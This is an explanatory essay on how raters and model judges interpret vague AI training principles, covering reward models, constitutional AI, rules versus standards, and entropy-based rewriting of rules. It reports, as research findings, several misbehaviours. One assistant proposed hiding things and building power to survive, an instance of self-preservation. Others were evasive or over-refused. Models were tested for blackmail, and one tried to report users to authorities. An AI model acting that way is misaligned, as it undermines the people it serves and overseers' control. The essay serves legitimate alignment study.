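# Applying vague written principles consistently when training and rating AI, and telling the principle from the rater's prior opinion

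## What written principles do in AI training and rating

In AI development, a written principle is a statement in ordinary language of how an AI system should behave. Developers train models on these principles. They also give the principles to raters, who may be people or other models, as the standard for judging responses. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its collection of principles a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document a Model Spec. Many principles are broad. A rater may be told only to choose the less harmful of two responses, and must then work out what "less harmful" means in a particular conversation.

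Raters who interpret a vague principle differently give the model inconsistent training signals. Even when raters agree, they may not be applying the principle, because they may have shared an opinion before reading it. How either problem affects the finished model depends on how the ratings are used in training.

### Preference ratings and reward models

A language model is first trained to predict text. This doesn't by itself make it answer questions usefully or refuse to help with a burglary, so developers train it further on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote answers for the model to imitate. Each contractor then ranked between four and nine responses to a single prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise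 comparisons.

Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model, a reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The gap between the numbers of two responses fixes the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

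If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over their comparisons. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors.

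The scores therefore reflect whatever the raters had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers. The contractors worked from written instructions and their own judgement, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. The instructions also changed, so the contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For a while they also marked whether each response was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would later use the text.

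### Constitutional AI, step by step

Rankings don't record the raters' reasons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that nobody can read tens of thousands of rankings and summarise them, and that a developer who changes the objective has to collect a new set. At Anthropic, they tried keeping human ratings for helpfulness but replacing those for harmlessness with a short list of principles for a model to apply. Today's constitutions are much longer, but the original procedure still shows most clearly where interpretation comes in.

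1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone designed to draw out harmful content. In one example a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers' program draws one of 16 principles at random, and the model writes a critique of its answer under that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer in the light of the critique. Critique and revision run four times for each prompt, with a fresh draw each time.
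4. The researchers train a new model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The new model produces two responses to each of a large set of harmful prompts.
6. A model judge (a language model in the role of rater) receives the conversation, one principle from a second list of 16, and the two responses as options A and B. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the rating.
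7. A reward model trains on these ratings together with the human ones for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds from there much as it did at OpenAI.

The model judge supplied 182,831 comparisons in this way.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) identifies the critique (step 2) and the choice between two responses (step 6) as the points where a model has to interpret the principles. Under a rule to minimise harm, a model could count only physical injury, or it could include emotional and reputational damage, and it could switch between these readings from case to case. Bai and colleagues themselves say that the second stage serves to "distill LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the reward model.

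People do some of the interpreting too. The researchers wrote the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they added worked examples to the judge's prompt, each showing one way to apply a principle. They also clamped the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned in writing before choosing. Without the clamp, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the resulting models gave extreme responses. Clamping kept the direction of each verdict but removed most of its strength.

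After step 7, the process no longer uses the principles. The reward model gives a response a score, but the score doesn't show which principle was behind a rating or how the judge interpreted it. If the judge read "harm" narrowly in half the cases and broadly in the rest, the reward model has learned some blend of the two readings.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and conflict

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current document, that they expect it to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases". These are separate defects, and fixing one may not help with the others.

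A principle is vague when it has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the principle applies. It is ambiguous when its words have more than one distinct meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) entry illustrates the difference with "bald", which is vague, and "bat", which is ambiguous. A speaker can clear up "bat" by adding that they mean the animal. "Bald" is harder to clear up, because most definitions just change which heads are borderline. Vagueness also makes individual raters inconsistent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1978 experiment in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and some contradicted themselves.

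The border between vagueness and ambiguity is not settled. The same encyclopedia classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, and He and colleagues use "ambiguity" for almost anything that makes it uncertain how a rule applies. Generality is also easy to mistake for ambiguity. "Aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without having two meanings, and "harm" may well be general in the same way. It is still worth using the terms narrowly when repairing a principle, because raters who attach different meanings to a word need a definition, whereas raters who share the meaning but disagree about a borderline case need to know where the line is.

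Principles can conflict even when each is clear, because they may favour different responses in the same case. Bai and colleagues print a sample in which this seems to happen within a single conversation. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and after one revision the model's answer condemns theft and suggests food banks. The next critique describes that answer as perfect. The one after it calls for stressing that theft is illegal and condemning it more strongly, and the model revises accordingly. The last critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the model removes it. Several of the 16 principles concern illegal activity and one concerns suitability for children, so the final answer probably depended on which principle was randomly drawn last.

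Defects of this sort are common. For 20 of 56 rules that He and colleagues adapted from Claude's constitutions, five model judges failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the scenarios.

### The resignation letter

Suppose a developer adopts the principle "show care for the user without being paternalistic". This is a shortened version of a principle from Askell and Carlsmith, who want Claude's helpfulness to come from "genuine care for users' overall flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest". A user writes that they are leaving their job without a new one and asks for a resignation letter. Response A is only the letter. Response B begins with a paragraph of warnings about lost income and the difficulty of finding work while unemployed, then gives the same letter. A rater has to decide which response fits the principle better.

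One sensible rater thinks of paternalism as interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry treats an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because whoever is acting believes it will do them good. Response B arguably meets the last two conditions, since the user did not ask for warnings and their only purpose is to benefit the user. But it is hard to find any interference, because the user gets the whole letter with no conditions attached and can send it that afternoon. On this reading, neither response is paternalistic, and the rater prefers B because it shows more care.

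Another rater, just as sensible, thinks of paternalism as a kind of disrespect. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good. The user has already said that there is no new job, so this rater thinks a paragraph explaining the risk treats them as someone who has not thought about it. The rater therefore judges B paternalistic and prefers A, which shows enough care by doing the task well. Tsai's test concerns motive, and it is unclear what a language model's motive would be, so a rater would have to go by what the paragraph conveys. A reply to Tsai, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), accepts that giving reasons can be objectionable but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will.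 A rater who follows the reply would want to know whether this user minds being warned, which is unclear from the request.

The case contains all three defects. "Paternalistic" has at least two serious readings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that the everyday word may be "too amorphous" for particular problems. Each reading is also vague, since a rater who objects to a paragraph of warnings might accept a single sentence. And the principle combines two requirements, care and restraint, which can favour different responses even when both are clear. In the longer document, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may express concern about a risky personal venture but should respect that the decision is the user's, and elsewhere they count excessive warnings as a fault. These passages help, but a rater still has to decide whether one paragraph is excessive.

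### Disagreement, and agreement for the wrong reason

Suppose ten raters judge the two letters, and six choose B while four choose A. The reward model will learn a weak preference for B that perhaps none of the ten holds, but the developer will see the split in the ratings.

Suppose that all ten choose B. They may have taken "paternalistic" to mean interference and chosen B for that reason. Or they may all think it foolish to quit without another job, and would have chosen B before reading the principle. A rater's prior opinion is the verdict they would give without having read the principle. If all ten raters share the same prior opinion and the principle doesn't change it, they agree completely even though the developer's text has had no effect.

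This second failure is harder to detect. A developer can find disagreement between raters by comparing their verdicts on the same case, which are all in the data. To find out whether the principle affected a verdict, the developer has to compare it with the same rater's opinion of the case before reading the principle, which ordinary rating data doesn't include. Even a perfect match would not prove a fault, since the rater's prior opinion can coincide with what the principle requires. The failure causes problems when that opinion conflicts with the principle, or when the developer rewrites the principle and the ratings don't change.

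Raters can agree because they follow the same instructions or because they already hold similar opinions. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen contractors' preferences, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. That is good evidence that the models had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but the result would look much the same if all the contractors had already held similar opinions. A separate group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened contractors did (77% against 73%), but neither figure separates the effect of the instructions from that of shared opinions.

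Anthropic ran into something close to this failure. In earlier work, its researchers asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, and the workers tended to reward canned refusals. Bai and colleagues blame those ratings for a model that often refused to discuss controversial questions. The instruction allowed the workers' preference for refusals, but the developers did not want it. For the 2022 comparisons, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the evasive models' scores fell. This suggests that a plain instruction can change how raters choose, though Anthropic had also switched to a different supplier of workers by then, which may explain some of the drop.

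The same paper offers mixed evidence on whether models respond to the wording of the principles. Using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the revised answers were, and with the largest models, skipping the critique step made no noticeable difference either. Both findings are consistent with a model that had already learned a working notion of harm in earlier training and needed little from the text. They are weak evidence for this, however, because many of the 16 principles nearly restated one another, and the instruction to revise named the harms anyway. But rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses did seem to improve the trained model's behaviour, though the researchers judged this by inspection.

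A rater's prior opinion can shape the ratings more uniformly when a single model does all the judging. Among ten people who share an opinion, one might still dissent. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, one model supplied every harmlessness rating, so any leaning it brought to the principles could affect all 182,831 comparisons, and the data include no second rater to disagree with it.

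## Choosing between a broad principle and detailed rules

Detailed rules can limit the influence of a rater's own opinions by leaving the rater less to decide. Instead of asking raters to apply "show care for the user without being paternalistic", a developer could tell them how many sentences of warning may accompany a resignation letter, and in what circumstances. But someone has to work out those details, and they may not cover the next request, such as help with a divorce petition. Lawmakers face a similar choice, and legal scholars have studied the drawbacks of each option.

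### Rules and standards in law

Legal theorists call this a choice between rules and standards. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of water pollution, where a rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later whether a particular one was hazardous.

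Broad principles and detailed rules differ by degree, and for Kaplow the difference depends more on what people understand in advance than on the wording. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, a vague ban on such substances works almost like a list. Similarly, raters who share a prior opinion may apply the word "paternalistic" as consistently as they would a rule, but that rule comes from their shared opinion and not from what the developer wrote.

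Kaplow argues that rules can be subtler than standards, contrary to a common assumption. A standard allows a judge to consider everything, but judges have limited time and in practice consider only a few factors. He points out that tax codes distinguish circumstances far more finely than a jury would if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. A rater with two minutes for each comparison is in a similar position. Told only to avoid paternalism, they may look at the length and tone of the warnings and move on. A page of guidance could make them check whether the user had already mentioned the risk or had asked for advice earlier in the conversation.

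### When detail is worth the cost

Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to settle the details. Standards cost more to apply, because each judge has to do that work again. Kaplow's argument therefore favours rules where similar cases recur often, and standards where cases are rare and varied. Suppose that settling a question in advance costs $F$, that each verdict on it costs $s$ under a standard and $r$ under a rule, and that the question comes up $n$ times. Writing the rule is cheaper overall when

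$$F < n\,(s - r)$$

The developer incurs $F$ once, while the right-hand side grows with every case. If people had made the roughly 183,000 comparisons in the 2022 constitutional AI experiment, and a clearer text had saved ten seconds on each, the saving would have been about 500 hours, enough time for a good deal of drafting. A model judge costs so little to run that the time saved hardly matters. But $s$ and $r$ should also include the harm from wrong or inconsistent verdicts, which still matters with a model judge because the reward model learns from those verdicts.

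Rating also lacks the published decisions that help make standards tolerable in law. When a court decides that a substance is hazardous, later courts can follow that decision, so the standard gradually becomes clearer. A rater who decides that one paragraph of warnings is too much usually records only a preference for response A, so the next rater has to interpret the same vague word from scratch. A developer who expects to rate thousands of conversations in which a user has already made up their mind therefore has a strong reason to decide beforehand how much warning is acceptable.

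Unusual cases are an argument for a broad principle. A user might be resigning as the only doctor on an island, or might hold a visa that depends on the job. A developer could spend weeks writing provisions for such people and see none of them in the data. But a simple rule, such as "no more than one sentence of warning", would give the wrong answer for the visa holder, who may need several sentences about deadlines. Raters also may not read a text that tries to cover everything. Kaplow notes that almost everyone may ignore extremely complex legal details, because learning them isn't worth the effort. A model judge can be given the whole text every time, which removes much of the effort of reading, but it may still misapply the text.

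### Experiments with broad and specific principles

In a study at Anthropic, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues tested how much worse a broad principle works in practice. They wanted to discourage five traits in a model's answers: risk-seeking, insistence on its own identity, and stated desires for power, survival and self-replication. They compared four specific principles for each trait with nine variations on "do what's best for humanity". One of the nine is a question about which response someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

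A model judge then compared the same pairs of responses to the same questions under each set of principles, and the researchers trained one reward model on each set of verdicts. Since only the principles differed, any difference between the two reward models must come from them. The researchers tested both reward models on nine collections of questions, most with 1,000 items, and counted how often each model scored the harmless answer above the risky one.

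The specific principles did somewhat better on average. The broad ones nearly matched them on some traits but did poorly on self-identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer slightly less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. That seems right, since a judge can easily see why an AI system that wants power might harm humanity, but it is less clear what is at stake when a chatbot claims to have a self.

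The order was reversed for ordinary harmfulness. The broad principles produced the more accurate reward model on 500 comparisons for which four crowdworkers had all agreed on the less harmful response. Among reward models trained on the specific principles, larger ones were better than smaller ones at spotting the five traits but worse at judging ordinary harmfulness, which those principles did not describe.

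The broad principles also worked only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With the specific principles, a reward model with 52 billion parameters could handle the simpler traits, such as a stated desire for power. The same large model made the verdicts in every case, so the difficulty was in learning from them, perhaps because verdicts under a broad principle follow a pattern that is harder to learn. Current models are far more capable, so the size threshold probably no longer matters in practice.

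Kundu and colleagues then trained complete assistants. One learned from the broad principles and from human ratings for helpfulness, and crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with the 2022 constitution. It also did better on a risk that the 2022 constitution had not targeted. The researchers asked both assistants what they would do if others might take away something essential to their survival. The assistant trained with the 2022 constitution typically suggested hiding the thing and building up its own power, while the one trained on broad principles refused to use deception merely to survive. This looks like a common weakness of detailed lists, which omit whatever their writers did not foresee. However, the comparison is less clean than the one between reward models, because the broad principles had also been paired with training questions about exactly this kind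 of behavior.

Another assistant, trained on the broad principles without any helpfulness ratings, became evasive after about 250 training steps. Whether this made it more or less harmless depended on the measure. Crowdworkers, whom the researchers had told to penalise evasive answers, marked it down, but it was the most harmless of the three assistants on an automatic score with no such penalty. Judging whether a broad principle worked therefore requires first deciding what "harmless" means, and the broad principle had left that kind of question open.

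Both assistants trained on the broad principles declined to take positions on almost every topic the researchers asked about, including immigration. Plenty of people would defend this, but Anthropic did not include political neutrality in any of the nine principles. Several do call for the response that puts humanity above the AI's own interests, and the judge may have supplied the neutrality by stretching this to cover opinions.

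Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, found a clearer advantage for detail, on a narrower task. They had one copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a doctor and another play a patient. A third copy, the critic, read the conversation and gave the doctor feedback under one of four constitutions, and the doctor then tried again. The longest constitution set out best practice for communicating with patients under six headings. Another covered only empathy, a third told the critic only that it was advising a doctor, and the last gave no guidance. The researchers then asked 215 people to compare the resulting conversations.

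People preferred the best-practice conversations for building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. They saw no clear difference in how well the doctor gathered or provided information. The best-practice version did worse than no constitution at making sure patients knew how to look after their health, even though one of its six headings covered this. Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate emotional sensitivity by adding suitable phrases, whereas managing an exchange of information takes planning. The format may also have contributed, because the critic had 100 words in which to apply dozens of bullet points and the doctor had 50 words for each reply.

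The "doctor" constitution was indistinguishable from no constitution on all six measures. Redgate and colleagues take this as support for detailed texts, but the support is weak. They say the constitution asks for the conduct of a good doctor, but the printed prompt contains no such standard and only instructs the critic to give feedback "as you see fit". The best-practice text also had an advantage, because the researchers drew the six questions for human raters from the same framework. Finally, they generated only two conversations per constitution and did not change the model's weights, so the study shows how a critic's wording affects the next attempt, but not what training on thousands of such attempts would do.

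In a more recent study, described in the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* (September 2026), Desiree Cho and colleagues added material based on Anthropic's constitution much earlier, during "midtraining". This stage comes after a model has learned from most of its general text and before developers train it to behave as an assistant. The resulting models were less likely than a control to blackmail in test scenarios, and some of the improvement survived later training on unrelated tasks. The improvement was less robust when the models faced pressure or conflicting values.

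Cho and colleagues also found that including constitutional content mattered more than how they structured it. Careful drafting could still matter, because structure is different from specificity and a well-organised text can be vague. The result suggests that a broad document can influence a model directly, without a rater first turning it into verdicts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards broader principles this year, though in different ways.

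Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic was replacing its simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, with a document that includes the reasoning behind its guidance. A spokesperson said that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". In the document, Askell and Carlsmith say that they generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules. They want Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any rule they might have written, and to act well where such a rule would have failed. They compare this to trusting experienced senior professionals without giving them a checklist. They keep some hard constraints, things Claude should never do, and try to explain the reasoning behind those too.

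A principle stated with its reason falls between a rule and a standard. It limits how a rater can reasonably judge the resignation letter case, without settling it in advance. If the reason for avoiding paternalism is that the decision belongs to the user, a response that withholds the letter until the user reconsiders is clearly wrong, though the paragraph of warnings remains debatable.

In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, says that a model can be given a constitution as instructions, but he considers its use in creating and grading training data more important. He would rather think of it as a guide to raising the model than as a law for the model to follow. This complicates the comparison with legal rules. A document meant to form a character can be discursive, but a person or model grading a response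 has to reach a verdict, and Anthropic's document has to serve both purposes. Carlsmith also wants a constitution to make behaviour fairly predictable, though he acknowledges that predictability has limits and tensions, and to let the public tell which behaviours a company intended. A broad text makes both aims harder to achieve, because when a model does something surprising, an outsider may be unable to tell a mistake from an unexpected exercise of judgement.

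OpenAI published its new Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it updated the document because models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions don't address. The company reorganised it around five broad values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A rater could cite that value in favour of either response to the resignation request, since including the warnings might help the user understand the choice, while leaving them out would treat the choice as already made.

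The new headings make the change look larger than it is. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz still reads the new text as a set of "rules of action", in contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the gap between the companies has, if anything, widened.

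OpenAI did remove most of the detailed guidance on style. Although questions of style arise in every response, a fixed rule would often be wrong because users' tastes differ a great deal. It would also seldom prevent much harm, because a poor choice of tone usually does little damage and a user who dislikes it can ask for something else. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI also deleted "love humanity" and "be curious", which he regards as values that deserved more prominence. Both are at least as broad as the five that replaced them, so OpenAI was also choosing between broad principles.

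Before the October rewrite, OpenAI had rejected the principle that Kundu and colleagues tested. It said that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wanted models to follow the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. The company argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. Models could still use OpenAI's stated goals to interpret ambiguous passages.

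### Whether judgement gives discretion back to the model

The main objection to relying on judgement is that the broad words still have to be interpreted, and in training a model often does this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), drawing on Kundu and colleagues, argues that a model will interpret "good for humanity" according to whatever its training data has taught it about the idea. Views that are common in the data may then count for more, and the developer may not discover this before releasing the model. Kundu and colleagues concede that their own short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". The unrequested neutrality on immigration is a mild example. If the developer and the judge disagreed on a question, the developer would have no sentence in the text to point to.

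One reply is that detailed rules only move the discretion elsewhere. No list covers every case, and a model that has learned to follow a list has little to guide it in the cases left out. Mowshowitz's earlier post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* called a purely rule-based approach "doomed as capabilities advance sufficiently". The survival question gives this some support, since the assistant trained on principles about conventional harms had no good answer to it. This is a reason to add broad principles to the rules, but it doesn't show that a developer should remove rules about cases it can foresee. The specific principles did better on the five targeted traits.

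Anthropic's approach suggests another reply, that a judge who knows why a principle exists has less freedom in applying it than one given only the word "paternalistic". This is plausible for a person. For a model, it depends on whether the explanation changes its verdicts or only helps it justify the ones it would have reached anyway. Neither Kundu and colleagues nor Redgate and colleagues compared a principle that came with reasons with the same principle alone, so their results leave this open.

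OpenAI tries to limit what a model may do with its judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns equally against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has made. This removes some discretion over actions but leaves the model to decide when to raise the concern, and two raters could disagree about that just as they did over the warnings in the resignation letter. Constantin also reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

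A developer can also keep the public document broad and put the detail into the grading instructions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes how researchers turned Claude's constitution into separately scored criteria, each with an adjustable weight. Overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback became two criteria, so a developer could penalise one more heavily than the other. The researchers still had to interpret the constitution to write the criteria, but they did so once and in writing, so a reader who disagrees with their interpretation can see where it departs from the original.

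## Rewriting a principle so that different readers apply it alike

A developer can keep a principle broad but reword it so that raters interpret it the same way. This requires a measure of how much their interpretations differ and a method for finding better wordings. He and colleagues developed both, using American law as their model. When a statute is unclear, a legislature can amend it, or an agency can issue regulations that specify what it requires. Judges can also follow shared conventions for interpreting the existing text. The researchers adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and, on a few of the most divisive ones, tried both changing the text and setting how it should be interpreted.

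### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

In these experiments a model judge reads a rule, a user's prompt and a response, and answers yes or no to whether the response complies. The researchers measure disagreement by the entropy of the answers. If a share $p$ of the judges answers yes, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If five judges all agree, the entropy is zero. If they split four to one, then $p = 0.8$ and the entropy is $0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72$ bits. A three to two split gives 0.97 bits, the maximum for five judges because they cannot split evenly. Most of the rise comes from the first dissenter. He and colleagues average the entropy over many scenarios, so a rule scores 0.36 if one judge dissents in half the scenarios and nobody dissents in the rest.

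The formula does not depend on which side was right. Four judges answering yes and one answering no gives the same entropy as the reverse, and five judges who all misread a rule in the same way get zero, the value for full agreement. Unlike the statistics kappa and alpha, the formula also does not correct for agreement expected by chance. Judges who ignore the rule and share a prior opinion can therefore produce low entropy.

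### Rules that divided five models

The researchers first assembled a panel of five open models: two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and one Llama model from Meta. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than today's best models. The scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

Twenty rules each split this panel in more than half of the scenarios. For one of them, the panel failed to agree in 94% of scenarios on whether a response "clearly" recognised a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. For another, which required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the panel failed to agree in 86% of scenarios.

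The way He and colleagues adapted the rules may explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic had written them as comparisons, such as choosing the response that most supports freedom and equality. The researchers turned each one into a requirement that a single response either meets or fails. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe. A judge comparing two recipes can call them equal on this point, but a judge who has to say whether one recipe "clearly" recognises a right to equality must decide whether failing to mention equality breaks the rule. The prompt allowed only yes or no, with no option for a rule that didn't apply. Five judges with identical views about equality could therefore give different answers, and a clause limiting the rule to conversations that involve equality would probably remove most of the disagreement.

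### Telling judges how to read a rule

One remedy is to keep the rule as written and tell every judge which interpretive strategy to use. He and colleagues wrote 12 strategies. "Narrow" follows textualism, the view that courts should apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a wider purpose. Under "Broad", which follows purposivism, the judge asks what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted it to achieve. The other ten adapt canons of construction, the rules of thumb that courts use for reading statutes. Under one canon, every word must add something to the meaning. Under another, a list is treated as complete, so anything missing from it counts as deliberately left out. A third forbids stretching a rule to situations it doesn't cover.

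The researchers tested the strategies on the five rules that had divided the panel most. For each rule, the best strategy cut the average entropy by a quarter to a third. On the equality rule, it fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when judges treated lists as complete, and on the rule about humanity's benefit, it fell from 0.76 to 0.57 when they gave effect to every word. A good deal of disagreement remained, and no strategy was best for all five rules. Reading broadly helped most with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but slightly raised the entropy of a rule about preferring human control.

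Restricting judges to fewer strategies can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that in principle it can't, because there are fewer readings to choose from. For example, if 12 strategies produce ten yes answers and two no answers, the entropy is 0.65. Restricting judges to the two strategies that gave no and any two of the others raises it to 1. The argument would hold if all the judges used one strategy and applied it identically, since the entropy would then be zero.

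Choosing a strategy also changes what the rule requires. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings overall, though the lean varied from rule to rule, and switching strategy often reversed a verdict. Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that a broad reading may explain why one of Anthropic's models sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for egregious wrongdoing. Claude's constitution included a rule to prefer responses "less risky for humanity in the long run", and on a broad reading, reporting a faked clinical trial could count as following it. This connection is speculative.

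The strategies need interpreting too. In the resignation letter case, a judge told to read broadly would ask why the developer wanted to avoid paternalism. A judge who decides the aim was to stop models obstructing people might accept the paragraph of warnings, while one who decides it was to treat people as competent might reject it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart for the point that canons of interpretation can reduce such uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they are themselves rules stated in general terms.

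### Rewriting the rule in a loop

The other remedy is to rewrite the rules. For this, He and colleagues replaced the panel with a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each rule 12 times, once under each strategy. They picked the five rules with the highest entropy across those readings. They then collected scenarios where the 12 verdicts had an entropy of at least 0.9, which means they split 8 to 4 or more evenly.

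In the simpler version of the loop, a smaller model receives the rule and three of the hard scenarios and writes ten revisions of the rule. The judge applies each revision under all 12 strategies, and the program keeps the revision with the lowest average entropy. The process repeats for up to ten rounds or until the improvement becomes negligible.

In the more elaborate version, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model as a rewriter. Its reward for a revision was

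$$R = 0.8\,(1-\bar{H}) + 0.2\,(1-d)$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy on the hard scenarios and $d$ is the edit distance, the amount of text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term discourages large edits, though not strongly. If the original rule has an average entropy of 0.95, leaving it untouched earns 0.24. Replacing every character of it would earn 0.76 if that brought the entropy down to 0.05.

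The researchers then measured the entropy of the original and revised rules on 5,000 fresh scenarios. These are the best revisions that passed a check by human annotators:

| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
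| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | respect | not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | minimise | prioritise actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimise | prioritise actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.027 is very low, roughly what would result if one of the 12 readings differed from the rest in one scenario out of 15 and all 12 agreed in the others.

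### Whether the revised rules require less

The first three revisions replace a requirement to do something with a prohibition. A pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so whether it complies with the original rule could depend on how the rule is read. It doesn't promote torture either, so it complies with the revised rule under any reading. Most WildChat conversations have nothing to do with torture, and the wording suggests that entropy may have fallen largely because the new rule requires nothing of them. Counting how many responses passed before and after the change would test this. Entropy alone can't, because it is low both when every response passes and when the rule sorts responses consistently.

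The paper's prose evidently swaps the original and revised versions of the torture rule, which makes a weakened duty look like a strengthened one. It says that the original only forbade promoting such treatment and that the revision created a duty to oppose it. But the paper's comparison of the rules before and after and its list of the 56 adapted rules both give "discourage and oppose" as the original, and its table of revisions includes "must not promote or condone" among the rewritten versions.

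Other revisions of the same rule also suggest that the version in the table gained consistency by losing some of the rule's content. One revision required responses to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, and all seven human annotators thought it mostly preserved the original meaning. The annotators scored each revision 1 if it kept the meaning, −1 if it changed it significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The version in the table averaged 0.43, so at least one annotator thought the meaning had changed significantly. He and colleagues say they selected for low entropy among revisions that a majority accepted, so the firmer version probably left more disagreement about how to apply the rule.

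The same thing could easily happen with the principle about care and paternalism. A rewriter might turn it into "do not prevent the user from carrying out a lawful decision". Both responses to the resignation request include the full letter, so every judge would agree that both pass. But the new wording doesn't cover whether the paragraph of warnings was a fault, which is what the developer wanted to know.

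The last two revisions need a different explanation, because a duty to "prioritise actions that reduce" risks doesn't look weaker than a duty to minimise them. Perhaps judges found "actions" easier to look for than an overall effect on humanity. They may also have agreed that recipes and homework answers fail the new rule, but that kind of agreement would be useless.

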